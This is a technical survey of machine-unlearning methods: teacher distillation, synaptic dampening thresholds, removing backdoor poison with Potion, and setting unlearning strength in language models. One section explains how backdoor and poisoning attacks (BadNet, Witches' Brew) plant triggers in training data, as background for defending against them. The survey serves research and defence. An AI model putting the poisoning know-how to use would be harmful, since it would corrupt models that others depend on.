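In Local Teacher Distillation, Dolgova and Stich train a teacher that has never seen the forget set but knows the part of the retain set most relevant to it. Each forgotten image gets its own target:

1. Run the original model on every training image and record its embedding h(x), the numbers in the layer just before the output.
2. Average the embeddings of the forgotten images to get h_F. Score each retained image by its cosine similarity to this average, s(x) = h(x)·h_F / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h_F‖), which is 1 if the two point in the same direction.
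3. Train a small teacher on the k retained images with the highest scores, using their correct labels.
4. Run the teacher on the forgotten images. Keep the three most likely classes for each and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%. These are the soft labels.
5. Train the original model on the retain set with correct labels and on the forget set with soft labels, multiplying the second loss by a weight β.

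The choice of neighbours is based on a simplified linear case with one forgotten example and one retained neighbour. If their similarity is s, the neighbour can't account for a share 1 − s² of the forgotten example's squared length. This share is 19% at a similarity of 0.9 and 75% at 0.5.

Choosing k is harder. If k is so small that every neighbour is a couch, the teacher will predict "couch" for everything. If k is too large, the teacher uses its limited capacity on images that have little to do with couches. Dolgova and Stich therefore use a diagnostic that doesn't need a retrained model. They take one gradient ascent step on the forget set with a copy of the original model, group the retained images by similarity, and measure how far accuracy falls in each group. The groups with the largest drops depend most on the forgotten images, and k should be large enough to include them.

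For the couches, they chose a minimum similarity of about 0.75, which gave a k of 1,000. As a further check, they trained teachers with k from 100 to 2,700. The teacher's accuracy on the forgotten couches fell, levelled off, and then fell again. The level stretch corresponded to similarities of about 0.72 to 0.76, which agrees with the diagnostic. A developer still has to judge when a drop is large enough to count, but can use this evidence to decide.

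In the experiment that removes half of the couches, the teacher classified 47.9% of the forgotten ones correctly, and the retrained model 47.4%. The teacher therefore gave a very good estimate of the retrained model's accuracy, although its own accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points over five runs, and a developer would normally have only one run. The unlearned model scored slightly higher, at 53.4%. The procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

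Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment with five other classes, again removing half of each.

| Class | Forgotten images: retrained | Forgotten images: unlearned | Test images of the class: retrained | Test images of the class: unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 47.4% | 53.4% | 49.6% | 43.0% |
| Shark | 54.9% | 49.5% | 43.3% | 30.8% |
| Oak tree | 61.1% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 44.4% |
| Hamster | 72.7% | 78.7% | 72.7% | 67.2% |
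| Apple | 79.3% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 74.4% |
| Road | 86.1% | 80.6% | 88.0% | 83.4% |

Forget accuracy was within 7 points of the retrained model's for every class and differed by about 6 points on average. A developer who somehow knew the average of the six retrained accuracies and aimed for it every time would have missed by about 12 points. The local teacher therefore appears to provide information about each deletion.

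The results are less encouraging on the test images, where accuracy on new images of the class was too low in all six cases, by up to 13 points. For couches and hamsters, the retrained model did about equally well on forgotten and new images. The unlearned model did 10 to 12 points better on the forgotten ones, so it had not fully forgotten them by the held-out standard of the previous section.

The method also did worse when less of the class remained. With 90% of the couches removed, forget accuracy was 11.4%, compared with 17.2% for retraining, and accuracy on the few couches the model was supposed to keep fell to 75.6%, compared with 98.8%. On the SVHN house-number images, a vision transformer that forgot half of the nines still recognised 84.3% of them, while a retrained one recognised 74.9%.

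### When the teacher is badly chosen

Dolgova and Stich also trained teachers on 1,000 retained images chosen at random, and on the 1,000 least similar to the forgotten couches. These teachers recognised 0.3% and 0% of the couches, respectively. The first result is unsurprising, since a random thousand would contain only about five couches. After unlearning, forget accuracy was 20.0% with random images and 15.9% with the least similar ones, far below the correct 47.4%. Neither teacher had been trained on the forget set, but both poorly approximated a retrained model's predictions, so a developer using them would still be tuning towards the wrong target.

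The usual checks would not have revealed the mistake, because accuracy on the whole retain set was 99.4% with all three choices of neighbours and test accuracy differed by only 0.3 points.

A teacher can also retain information about the forgotten data. Dolgova and Stich built one on top of the original model's embeddings. The original model had learned those embeddings partly from the forgotten images, so the teacher still recognised 98.5% of the forgotten couches, and the unlearned model recognised 99.4%. When they skipped the teacher and made soft labels directly from the neighbours' labels, forget accuracy was 83.3% with 500 neighbours and 67.1% with 1,000.

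Other choices mattered less. A small convolutional network and a full-sized ResNet-56 gave nearly the same forget accuracy as the small ResNet-8 that Dolgova and Stich normally used. Stopping the teacher's training anywhere between 30% and 99% accuracy on its own images also made little difference to the final model.

### The settings that remain

| Method | What the developer needs | Settings still open | Added computation |
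|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | The retain set, or part of it | Learning rate, share of the retain set to use | Predictions from two teachers at every step |
| Reference-Guided Unlearning | The retain set and labelled held-out images | Learning rate, w | Predictions for held-out images, which the developer can compute once and store |
| Local Teacher Distillation | The whole retain set | k, β, learning rate, number of epochs, when to stop training the teacher | One pass over the training data, plus training the teacher |

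The added computation is small in each case. In the couch experiment, Local Teacher Distillation took about 186 seconds without its teacher, so the teacher adds about 40 seconds to the total of 227. Searching for settings takes much longer, and seven complete runs take more time than retraining once.

Mirlach and colleagues tried four learning rates on the smaller network and values of w from 0.1 to 0.9. For their CIFAR-10 ablations, they fixed a learning rate ten times as high for forgetting half of the images as for forgetting a tenth, so settings that suit one request may not suit the next. The held-out reference doesn't indicate which candidate to keep.

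Dolgova and Stich give a rule that doesn't require retraining. From the candidates with over 90% accuracy on the retain set and over 70% on the retained images of the affected class, they choose the one with the lowest forget accuracy. The two thresholds are guesses, and the rule favors more forgetting as long as both are met, which is wrong for privacy requests. They report that using the teacher's accuracy on the forget set as the target led to much the same settings. This second rule is better justified because the teacher's accuracy is an estimate of the retrained model's.

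The evidence covers only forget sets whose images resemble one another. If a request covered couches, sharks and roads, the average embedding might not be close to any of them, and its nearest neighbours could be the wrong images to learn from. Dolgova and Stich suggest finding neighbours for each forgotten image separately, or grouping the forget set and training a teacher for each group, but they have not tested either. For 250 forgotten images, separate searches would take about 12 million comparisons instead of 50,000, which is still manageable.

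## Setting a damping threshold automatically

Damping needs no held-out data, teacher or further training. In Selective Synaptic Dampening, the usual method, the amount of forgetting depends mainly on the importance threshold, α. Schoepf and colleagues proposed a formula that calculates α from the size of the forget set, so it doesn't have to be tuned.

### From importance to damping

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* measures importance with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a parameter θ_i and a dataset D, this is

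F_i(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ (∂ℓ(θ; x, y) / ∂θ_i)²

The derivative shows how much the loss on one example would change if the parameter moved slightly. Squaring it keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out, and the sum runs over all the examples in D. The method then compares the parameter's importance to the forget set D_f with its importance to the whole training set:

r_i = F_i(D_f) / F_i(D)

A ratio of 30 means that the parameter matters 30 times as much to the average forgotten image as to the average training image. The method selects every parameter with r_i > α and multiplies it by

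β_i = min(λ / r_i, 1)

A smaller λ damps parameters more strongly, and the limit of 1 stops a large λ from making them grow. With λ = 1, two thresholds have the following effects.

| Ratio r | Share of its value the parameter keeps at α = 10 | Share it keeps at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 9.1% | 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 90 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The damping factor is meant to avoid treating a parameter slightly over the threshold like one far above it, but there is still a large jump at the threshold. At α = 10, a parameter with a ratio of 9 keeps its full value, while one with a ratio of 11 loses 91% of it.

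This may be why λ matters so little. When Schoepf and colleagues searched over both settings for CIFAR-100's rocket class, the results depended almost entirely on α, and λ made a notable difference only when it was 0. At α = 10, a selected parameter keeps less than 10% of its value when λ is 1 and less than 1% when λ is 0.1, so it loses most of its value in both cases.

Damping is much faster than retraining. In the original experiments, forgetting the rocket class on ResNet18 took 120 seconds, including about 111 seconds to load and evaluate the model, while retraining took 1,805 seconds. The method changed only 1.7% of the parameters. The developer can also delete the training data after calculating F_i(D) once, because each new request requires only F_i(D_f). These savings make the method attractive for small devices with limited power, and *FiCABU* (2025) adapts it for them. A developer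 can therefore try many thresholds quickly, but still needs a way to recognise the right one.

### Why one threshold doesn't suit every request

The ratio r_i has a ceiling that depends on the size of the forget set. Because the forget set is part of the training data, a parameter's importance to the whole is a weighted average of its importance to the forget set and to the retain set D_r:

F_i(D) = (|D_f|/|D|) × F_i(D_f) + (|D_r|/|D|) × F_i(D_r)

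The second term can't be negative, so r_i can't exceed |D|/|D_f|. This upper bound is 100 if the forget set is 1% of the data and 10 if it is 10%. A threshold at or above the bound selects nothing.

This probably explains why Muizz and colleagues found that damping suddenly stopped working at a threshold of 10 on CIFAR-10, where each class is 10% of the data. The ceiling is exact only if the program squares each example's gradient separately. If it averages gradients over a batch before squaring them, ratios can exceed the ceiling.

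Below the ceiling, the usable range of α, which Schoepf and colleagues describe as a plateau, still varies by task. If α is too low, damping destroys knowledge the model should keep, and accuracy on the remaining data falls. If α is too high, damping changes little, and a membership attack still identifies the forgotten images as training data. Schoepf and colleagues located the plateau for the same rocket photographs under two sets of labels.

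| Task | Accuracy suffers below | Attack score rises above |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets as a class of their own (CIFAR-100) | about 10 | about 80 |
| Rockets as part of a vehicle class (CIFAR-20) | about 5 | about 25 |

The ceiling is 100 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that rockets in CIFAR-20 share their label with tanks and tractors. The parameters that produce this label then also matter to many retained images, so fewer of these parameters are specialised enough to pass a high threshold.

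Any threshold between 10 and 25 would work for both rocket tasks, but not for every class. When ResNet18 had to forget the whole class of babies, a threshold of 10 reduced its accuracy on the other classes from 76.4% to 44.1%. Raising the threshold to 20 restored that accuracy to 73.0%, and the model still recognised no babies. A vision transformer forgot too little of some classes. At a threshold of 5, it still recognised 36.9% of lamps and 53.5% of electrical devices, when both figures should have been 0%.

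*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* acknowledges that finding suitable values is a practical limitation, but reports that all its values of α lay between 5 and 50. A value in that range can still be unsuitable, because the plateau for the rocket subclass runs only from 5 to 25. The values also came from searches on just two classes, rockets and a group of vehicles, and the failures on babies, lamps and electrical devices occurred when those values were applied to other classes.

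The plateau can also be misleading for a privacy request, because its upper edge depends on a low attack score. Even a retrained model has a high score on some subclasses, such as babies, so a developer who lowered α until the score was near zero would make the model forget too much.

Variants of the method change what the threshold means. One estimates importance from how sensitive the model is to changes in each parameter, so it needs no labels. Lanyon and colleagues explain that this version also divides each ratio by the largest one in the same layer. The ratios then lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 10 would select nothing. *FALCON* (2025) adapted the original method to language models and searched 20 combinations of threshold (0.1 to 5) and damping constant (0.0001 to 1).

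Fixed values are still in use. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) removes a single record with α = 10 and λ = 1, the values that the original experiments used to remove whole classes of images.

### A formula for the threshold

Schoepf and colleagues base their adaptive version on three assumptions:

1. λ can stay at 1, which leaves only α to choose.
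2. Most datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, with frequencies that roughly follow a power law.
3. Similar examples share the parameters that memorise them. Forgetting 500 rockets therefore requires changing fewer parameters than the total for forgetting each rocket separately.

Let x be the percentage of the training data that the developer wants to remove. From the second and third assumptions, Schoepf and colleagues conclude that the percentage of parameters to damp should grow with x, but more and more slowly. They use log(1 + x), which is 0 when there is nothing to forget. The parameters to damp are the ones with the highest ratios, so α has to be the value that leaves exactly this percentage above it:

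p = 100 − log(1 + 100 × |D_f|/|D|)

α = the p-th percentile of r_i over all parameters

The printed formula divides importance to the full data by importance to the forget set. This must be a misprint, because the selection rule compares α with the inverse ratio, forget importance divided by full importance. A high percentile of the printed ratio would probably give a threshold that almost no parameter could pass.

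The paper also doesn't state the base of the logarithm. In most programming languages "log" means the natural logarithm, but the table gives both versions for a dataset of 50,000 images.

| Images to forget | Share of data | p, natural log | Parameters damped, natural log | p, base 10 | Parameters damped, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 99.82 | 0.18% | 99.92 | 0.08% |
| 500 | 1% | 99.31 | 0.69% | 99.70 | 0.30% |
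| 2,500 | 5% | 98.21 | 1.79% | 99.22 | 0.78% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 97.60 | 2.40% | 98.96 | 1.04% |

Forgetting 10% of the data instead of 1% damps about 3.5 times as many parameters with either base of the logarithm. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters. With the natural logarithm, the rule damps about 76,000 of them to forget 500 images (about 150 per image) and 264,000 to forget 5,000 (about 50 per image).

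The assumptions determine only the general shape of the curve. The square root of x also starts at 0 and grows more and more slowly, and so does log(1 + x) multiplied by any constant. The base of the logarithm sets that constant, and the natural logarithm damps 2.3 times as many parameters as base 10. The developer has no setting to tune because Schoepf and colleagues fixed the scale in advance for every network and dataset. They consider a general theoretical guarantee practically intractable and rely on experiments to support the choice.

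Fixing the share of parameters has a clear advantage over fixing α because the threshold automatically stays below the ceiling. The rule therefore always selects some parameters, whereas a threshold of 10 selected none on CIFAR-10. The rule also protects against selecting far too many, which is probably what happened when the same threshold was used to unlearn babies from ResNet18.

### Where the formula works and where it overshoots

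The adaptive rule was very reliable at forgetting whole classes. Schoepf and colleagues tested ten CIFAR classes on two networks, and forget accuracy fell to 0% in all 20 cases, including lamps and electrical devices, which the fixed settings had only partly forgotten. After ResNet18 unlearned the baby class, accuracy on the other classes was 76.1% with the adaptive rule, 44.1% with the fixed settings and 73.1% with retraining. The rule sometimes did slightly worse than the fixed settings. Forgetting CIFAR-20's natural scenes lowered accuracy on the other classes from 82.1% to 79.3%, whereas the fixed settings did not lower it.

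Subclasses are harder because the right accuracy on the forget set is no longer 0%. In the table, "fixed" refers to the thresholds used in the original experiments, which were 10 for ResNet18 and 25 for the vision transformer.

| Subclass | ResNet18: retrained | ResNet18: fixed | ResNet18: adaptive | Transformer: retrained | Transformer: fixed | Transformer: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
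| Baby | 80.0% | 8.9% | 0% | 93.2% | 94.1% | 40.7% |
| Lamp | 23.0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Mushroom | 10.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 26.6% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Rocket | 10.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 22.3% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Sea | 91.5% | 75.4% | 34.2% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 84.8% |

The adaptive rule over-forgot in all ten cases and missed the retrained model's accuracy by an average of 32 points, compared with 19 for the fixed settings. Schoepf and colleagues describe the sea results as stronger unlearning, but for a privacy request those results are further from the target, at least in forget accuracy.

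These errors arise because the formula doesn't estimate how well the model should still do on the forgotten images. It damps the same share of parameters for 500 rockets with their own label, 500 rockets labelled as vehicles and 500 babies labelled as people, although the right forget accuracy is different in each case. The importance ratios contain some information about overlap with the retain set, since a parameter that also matters for retained images will have a lower ratio. But the rule always damps the top 0.69%, however low those ratios are.

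The other scores might not reveal the error. After the vision transformer forgot the baby subclass, it recognised fewer than half as many babies as it should have, but its other scores were close to the retrained model's. Its accuracy on the remaining data was 94.2%, compared with 94.5% for the retrained model, and the membership attack labelled 80.0% of the forgotten images as training data, compared with 77.4%.

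Random deletions did not cause this problem. After ResNet18 unlearned 100 random CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy on them averaged 95.3%, the same as before and close to the retrained model's 94.1%. Accuracy on the remaining data also stayed at 90.7%, whereas the fixed settings lowered it to 88.7% on average. The rule did well here because it changed very little, as retraining does.

Schoepf and colleagues designed the rule mainly for correcting data entry errors, where a developer knows that some labels are wrong but doesn't know the right ones. Training on random labels would be a poor remedy, because each record's features are genuine and the model could learn another wrong answer for them. The researchers randomly changed some of the labels in an online shop's data, then trained small networks on it to predict whether deliveries would be early, on time or late. They then unlearned the mislabelled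 records and measured accuracy on later orders, repeating this 100 times for each error rate and network size.

In the largest of the three networks, which had five layers of 250 neurons, unlearning raised test accuracy from 86.2% to 87.1% when 2.5% of the labels were wrong. Retraining reached 86.5%, possibly because it loses useful data along with the errors and because exposure to some errors makes a model more robust. With 10% of the labels wrong, unlearning lowered the largest network's accuracy from 86.6% to 82.5%. At the same error rate, the middle-sized network, with three layers of 100 neurons, went from 86.9% to 87.0%. The formula prescribes the same share of parameters for both networks, so it can't adjust for this difference.

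Such failures are much easier to catch than the failures on babies, because the developer can test the model on new, correctly labelled data and keep the original if unlearning has made it worse.

### When the developer has found only some of the poison

Sometimes even a retrained model would be the wrong target. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model then predicts that class for images containing the trigger and behaves normally on others. If the developer finds and deletes only some of the altered images, a retrained model will learn the trigger again from the ones that remain.

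*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) uses γ for the share of the manipulated data that the developer has found, and notes that the task becomes harder as γ falls. The right comparison is a model trained without any of the manipulated data, including any the developer has not found. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, cite an earlier experiment with a simple attack called BadNet, in which retraining removed the backdoor when all the manipulated images were left out, but not when only a random half were.

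Damping can in principle do better than retraining here. If the poisoned images share a trigger, the parameters that respond to it should be important to all of them, including those the developer has found. Shrinking these parameters should weaken the model's response to the trigger in any image that contains it. Damping also involves no further training on the retain set, so the model can't relearn the trigger from the poisoned images still hidden there, as it could with methods that repair the model by training on that set again.

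The developer still has to choose α, and the adaptive rule is little help because it needs the size of the forget set. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 training images carry the trigger and the developer has found only 100. With the natural logarithm, the formula gives 0.18% as the share of parameters to damp. If the developer had found all 1,000, it would give 1.10%, about six times as many.

An ordinary search can also give a better model a lower score. The obvious score to maximise is one that rises with lower accuracy on the forget set and higher accuracy on the retain set. In this example, the retain set contains the 900 poisoned images that nobody has found, with the attacker's labels. A perfectly healed model would predict different labels for most of those images, so its accuracy on the retain set could fall by up to 1.8 points. *Potion* (2024), a second paper by Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup,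 therefore describes such a search as having "an ill-defined target".

### Searching until the poison stops working

*Potion* replaces the score with a stopping rule. The developer measures accuracy on the poisoned images found so far, meaning the share to which the model still gives the attacker's label, and the search then works as follows:

1. Start with damping so weak that it does no damage to the model.
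2. Apply the damping and measure accuracy on the found poison.
3. If this accuracy is still above a fraction ρ of its starting value, make the damping 10% stronger and try again.
4. Stop at the first setting where it has fallen to that fraction or below. The suggested value of ρ is 20%.

If the model initially gives the attacker's label to every found image, the search stops once the model does so for at most 20% of them. The rule doesn't measure damage, but because the search starts with weak settings, the developer keeps the gentlest one that meets the target. The search doesn't use the retain set's labels or the total number of poisoned images. Increasing the strength tenfold takes 25 steps, and the developer can test several strengths in parallel.

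*Potion* combines this search with a version of damping that is less sensitive to outliers. Its experiments used two networks, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the training data poisoned. The developer in these experiments had found anywhere from one to all of the poisoned images.

| Method | Poison healed | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Potion* | 93.7% | 1.4 points |
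| Tuned Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
| Retraining without the found poison | 40.7% | – |

Retraining probably scores as high as it does because the experiments include cases where the developer has found all or most of the poison. The figures show that a method with a guessed target can greatly outperform retraining on the wrong data. The improvement over ordinary damping comes from the new search and the new damping method together, so these figures don't show how much the search contributes.

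### How much the guess of 20% matters

The right value of ρ depends on the attack. If an attacker put the trigger on random CIFAR-10 images, about a tenth of them would already belong to the attacker's class. A healed model should still label those correctly, so its accuracy on the found poison should be about 10%. If all the images came from other classes, accuracy should be close to 0%. A target of 20% leaves some poison active in both cases but lowers the risk of damage.

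An error in ρ matters less when the trigger stops working suddenly. If accuracy on the found poison drops from 90% to 5% in a single step, every ρ between those values selects the same model. If it falls by 8 points per step, lowering ρ from 50% to 20% takes four more steps and makes the damping 46% stronger. A developer can find out which case applies without a retrained model by plotting the accuracy at each step.

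The number of images found also matters. With a single image, accuracy can only be 100% or 0%, so any ρ below 100% gives the same result. The search stops as soon as the model no longer assigns the attacker's label to that image, even if the trigger still works on others. With five images, accuracy changes in steps of 20 percentage points.

False alarms are more dangerous. Suppose 30% of the images the developer flagged as poison are actually clean, and a healed model classifies 90% of these correctly. Accuracy on the flagged images will then be at least 27% even when the trigger is completely gone. The search has a target of 20%, so it keeps strengthening the damping until the model fails on clean images.

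Even without such a search, wrongly flagged images harm damping, because they make it shrink parameters that clean data need. Li and colleagues found that Selective Synaptic Dampening could remove poison effectively when the list of suspects was reasonably accurate, but the model's accuracy dropped significantly when the list included many clean images. Wrongly flagged images affected retraining much less, since losing some clean training images does little harm.

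For other attacks, falling accuracy is the wrong signal. In the Witches' Brew attack, the attacker adds an invisible pattern to correctly labeled training images, and training on these images causes the model to misclassify certain test images. A healed model should still classify the poisoned training images correctly, so a search that waited for accuracy on them to fall to 20% would destroy knowledge the model should keep. A developer would have to monitor the misclassified test images instead.

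Approximate methods can fail even when the developer has found all the poison. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that every poisoned image had been identified and found that results still varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. After an attack that gave CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, two methods preserved the model's utility, but the model still reproduced nearly all of the wrong labels. A third method made the model predict only one class. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) showed that existing unlearning algorithms were ineffective against the Witches' Brew attack even with full access to the manipulated data, whereas retraining without that data worked.

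### Finding more of the poison first

Li and colleagues try to find enough of the poisoned training images to make retraining work again. Their method starts from a single test image that the model misclassifies because of the attack, and estimates how much each training image contributed to that prediction. It then alters the test image, for example by blurring or rotating it and giving it a random label, and repeats the estimate. The contributions of poisoned images fall consistently, while those of clean images show no clear trend. The method flags a training image if its contribution falls by more than a threshold τ under nearly all of the alterations.

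They tested this on three attacks, including BadNet and Witches' Brew, with between 125 and 500 poisoned training images. In every setting, their method led to better unlearning than five other ways of detecting the poison. This is a strong result for developers who can retrain after finding the poison. Those who can't still need an approximate method and have to choose how strongly to apply it.

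The detection step also requires the developer to choose τ and how many alterations may fail to produce a large enough fall. In the experiments, detection settings were tuned on a small validation set. Criteria that are too strict leave some poison in the training data, while criteria that are too loose put clean images on the list. Including clean images matters little for retraining but can seriously damage a model that the developer repairs by damping.

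Researchers have since looked for methods that depend less on the kind of corruption. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025), for example, aims at a universal method for unlearning corrupted data. For now, a developer who uses damping against poison must know something about the attack before choosing a stopping rule, especially whether the attacker changed the labels and how many of the suspected images are likely to be clean.

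## Setting unlearning strength in language models

Researchers tested most of the methods so far on image classifiers, which they could retrain in minutes or hours. A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and developers can't afford to repeat that stage for every deletion request. For some requests, they also wouldn't know which documents to leave out.

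Hazardous knowledge is the clearest example. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the real danger, such as methods for reconstructing viruses, so that publishing them doesn't give attackers a guide. A developer tries to lower a model's accuracy on these questions without harming its general abilities, including its knowledge of general biology.

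To produce a retrained model for this request, someone would have to choose a cutoff between a school textbook and a virology protocol, then sort the whole pretraining collection by it. Developers who chose different cutoffs would get different retrained models, with different accuracy on the same questions. Li and colleagues add that existing unlearning methods struggle when the developer doesn't have all the relevant training data.

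As with bias removal, a developer doesn't need the exact target here and can push accuracy towards 25%, the score from guessing among four answers. Choosing how much neighbouring knowledge to lose is harder. Li and colleagues warn that removing knowledge of cybersecurity may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggest offering the original model to approved users.

### Benchmarks with planted data

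Researchers avoid repeating pretraining by introducing the data to be forgotten, called the forget set, during fine-tuning. They train a pretrained model further on a small dataset that includes the forget set. To get a retrained model, they repeat only the fine-tuning, without the forget set.

The TOFU benchmark has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Its forget sets contain 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which is 40, 200 or 400 questions. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining Llama-2-7B without 5% of the invented authors took 5,240 seconds, while an ordinary unlearning run took 267 seconds. OpenUnlearning, a shared collection of code and models, supplies ready-made unlearned and retrained models for TOFU. MUSE, another benchmark, uses BBC news articles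 and the Harry Potter books.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each forgotten question, the evaluator calculates a truth ratio for both models, which compares the probabilities the model gives to wrong and correct answers. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two models' truth ratios could have come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, and researchers usually treat a value above 0.05 as a match.

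The same cutoff is much stricter for large forget sets. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and p falls below 0.05 when this gap exceeds roughly 1.36√(2/n) for n questions. The gap needed is about 30 percentage points for 40 questions, 14 for 200 and 10 for 400. A model can therefore pass with 1% of the authors forgotten and fail with 10%, even if it is equally far from the retrained model in both cases.

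MUSE measures how closely a model's text matches the forgotten passages (verbatim memorization) and how well the model answers questions about them (knowledge memorization). Its privacy score is based on the difference between a membership attack's success on the model and its success on the retrained model. Liu and colleagues report the following results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Data and model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Knowledge of the retain set |
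|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| News, gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Books, original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Books, gradient ascent | 89.2 | 37.7 | 56.8 |

Gradient ascent ruined the news model, but the books model still reproduced most of the text. The retrained models score well above zero on both kinds of memorization, so a developer who aimed for zero would unlearn too strongly. MUSE nevertheless treats lower memorization as better.

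Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, aim to erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, and argue that this is usually consistent with matching a retrained model. The MUSE figures suggest that the two aims can differ a good deal.

Choosing settings or checkpoints by forget quality means tuning with the retrained model. Some of the methods below use that model more directly, in training or in the stopping rule.

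### Loss weights and β

Gradient difference, the language-model counterpart of NegGrad+, minimises

λ × (average loss on the retain set) − (average loss on the forget set)

A smaller λ, the weight on the retain-set term, makes the model forget more. In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe λ as a setting the developer has to tune. They also note that extreme gradients from the forget set can overwhelm the retain-set term. A value of λ that balances the forget and retain terms at the start may therefore be too small later.

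Wang and colleagues tracked the damage to Llama-2-7B as it forgot 5% of TOFU's authors in about 60 steps of gradient ascent. At each step, they estimated the harm to the rest of the model by taking the dot product of the unlearning objective's gradient and the gradient of the model's loss on other data. The harm was especially severe between steps 20 and 40, and it roughly matched or exceeded the effect on the forget set. A 20-step difference in when unlearning stops could therefore determine whether the model remains useful.

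One remedy is to push less on words the model has already forgotten. As with image classes, gradient ascent pushes on a correct token (a word or part of a word) in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability. Wang and colleagues multiply each token's loss by p^α. With α = 1, and the weight held fixed during each step, the push becomes p(1 − p). As p falls from 50% to 1%, this push falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, while the push from ordinary gradient ascent rises from 0.50 to 0.99. Wang and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping.

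Negative preference optimization, or NPO, puts a similar brake on whole answers. It minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) × ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the current model's probability for the answer and p₀ is the original model's. Yang and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to gradient ascent with each example's gradient multiplied by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The weight is 1 at the start, when p = p₀, and falls as the answer becomes less likely. The setting β determines how quickly it falls.

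| Answer's probability compared with the original | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A tenth | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| One ten-billionth | 0.18 | 0.00002 | 0.0000000002 |

During unlearning, a long answer can easily become ten billion times less likely. At that point, NPO's gradient weight for the answer is still about a fifth of its initial value with β = 0.1, but effectively zero with β = 1.

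The formula measures progress from the original model, which the developer has, but the right stopping point depends on the probability a retrained model would give the answer, which the developer doesn't know. If the retain set makes an answer easy to guess, unlearning should barely lower that answer's probability, but it should make a random phone number very unlikely. A single β slows unlearning in the same way for both.

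Yang and colleagues compared ways of distributing these weights. When the weights were concentrated on a few tokens, the model didn't forget enough, and when they were nearly equal, it lost too much other knowledge. Their simplified formulas for the weights still require someone to choose an exponent, also called β, that controls how evenly the weights are spread.

### How far to steer the activations

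Representation steering changes a model's internal activations instead of directly lowering the probability of an answer. The best-known version is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

(average of ‖h(x_F) − c u‖²) + α × (average of ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²)

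The vector h(x) holds the activations at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of a text x, and h₀ is the same vector in the original model. The first term moves the activations for forgotten texts x_F towards a point at distance c from zero in a fixed random direction u. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations for retained texts x_R where they were. Scrambling the activations makes the model less confident about the forgotten subject, so it gives wrong or meaningless answers.

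The right c depends on the layer, and a value that works well in an early layer may be far too small in a later one. Dang and colleagues found that the forgetting loss failed to converge when the activations for the forgotten texts were longer than c, which made RMU less effective in the middle and later layers. They also added noise to the activations of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how much the output of later layers changed. Deeper layers were less sensitive, so they need a larger disturbance for the same effect.

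They also derive a formula for c. If the layers after the chosen one act roughly like a matrix J, and ĥ is the average activation for the forgotten texts, then, ignoring a small error term,

c = (Ju)·(Jĥ) / ‖Ju‖²

This is the length of Jĥ along the direction Ju, in units of ‖Ju‖. It depends on the layer, the forgotten texts and the random direction, so no single value suits every case. But the formula gives the c that changes the later layers' output least, which isn't necessarily related to what a retrained model would do.

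Adaptive RMU improves on RMU by setting c in proportion to the length of the activations, so c adjusts to the layer automatically. It works well at most layers and needs no extra computation. The developer still chooses the multiplier, the layer and α. Since the random direction is unrelated to a retrained model's activations, even a perfectly converged run can't show that the model has forgotten the right amount.

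### Proxy answers for a missing model

Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed stopping threshold can't work, because the best stopping point varies with the model, the data and the individual example. Their method, EGUP, uses another language model to estimate what a retrained model would answer. These estimates, which they call proxy answers, mark where over-forgetting begins.

EGUP produces proxy answers by giving the second model several questions, each with the true answer and the answer of a model that never learned the facts. It then prompts the second model to answer a new question as if it had not learned the facts either. In one example, an invented author writes French literature. A model that never learned this answered "alternate history", and GPT-4o's proxy answer was "science fiction", which is wrong in a similar way.

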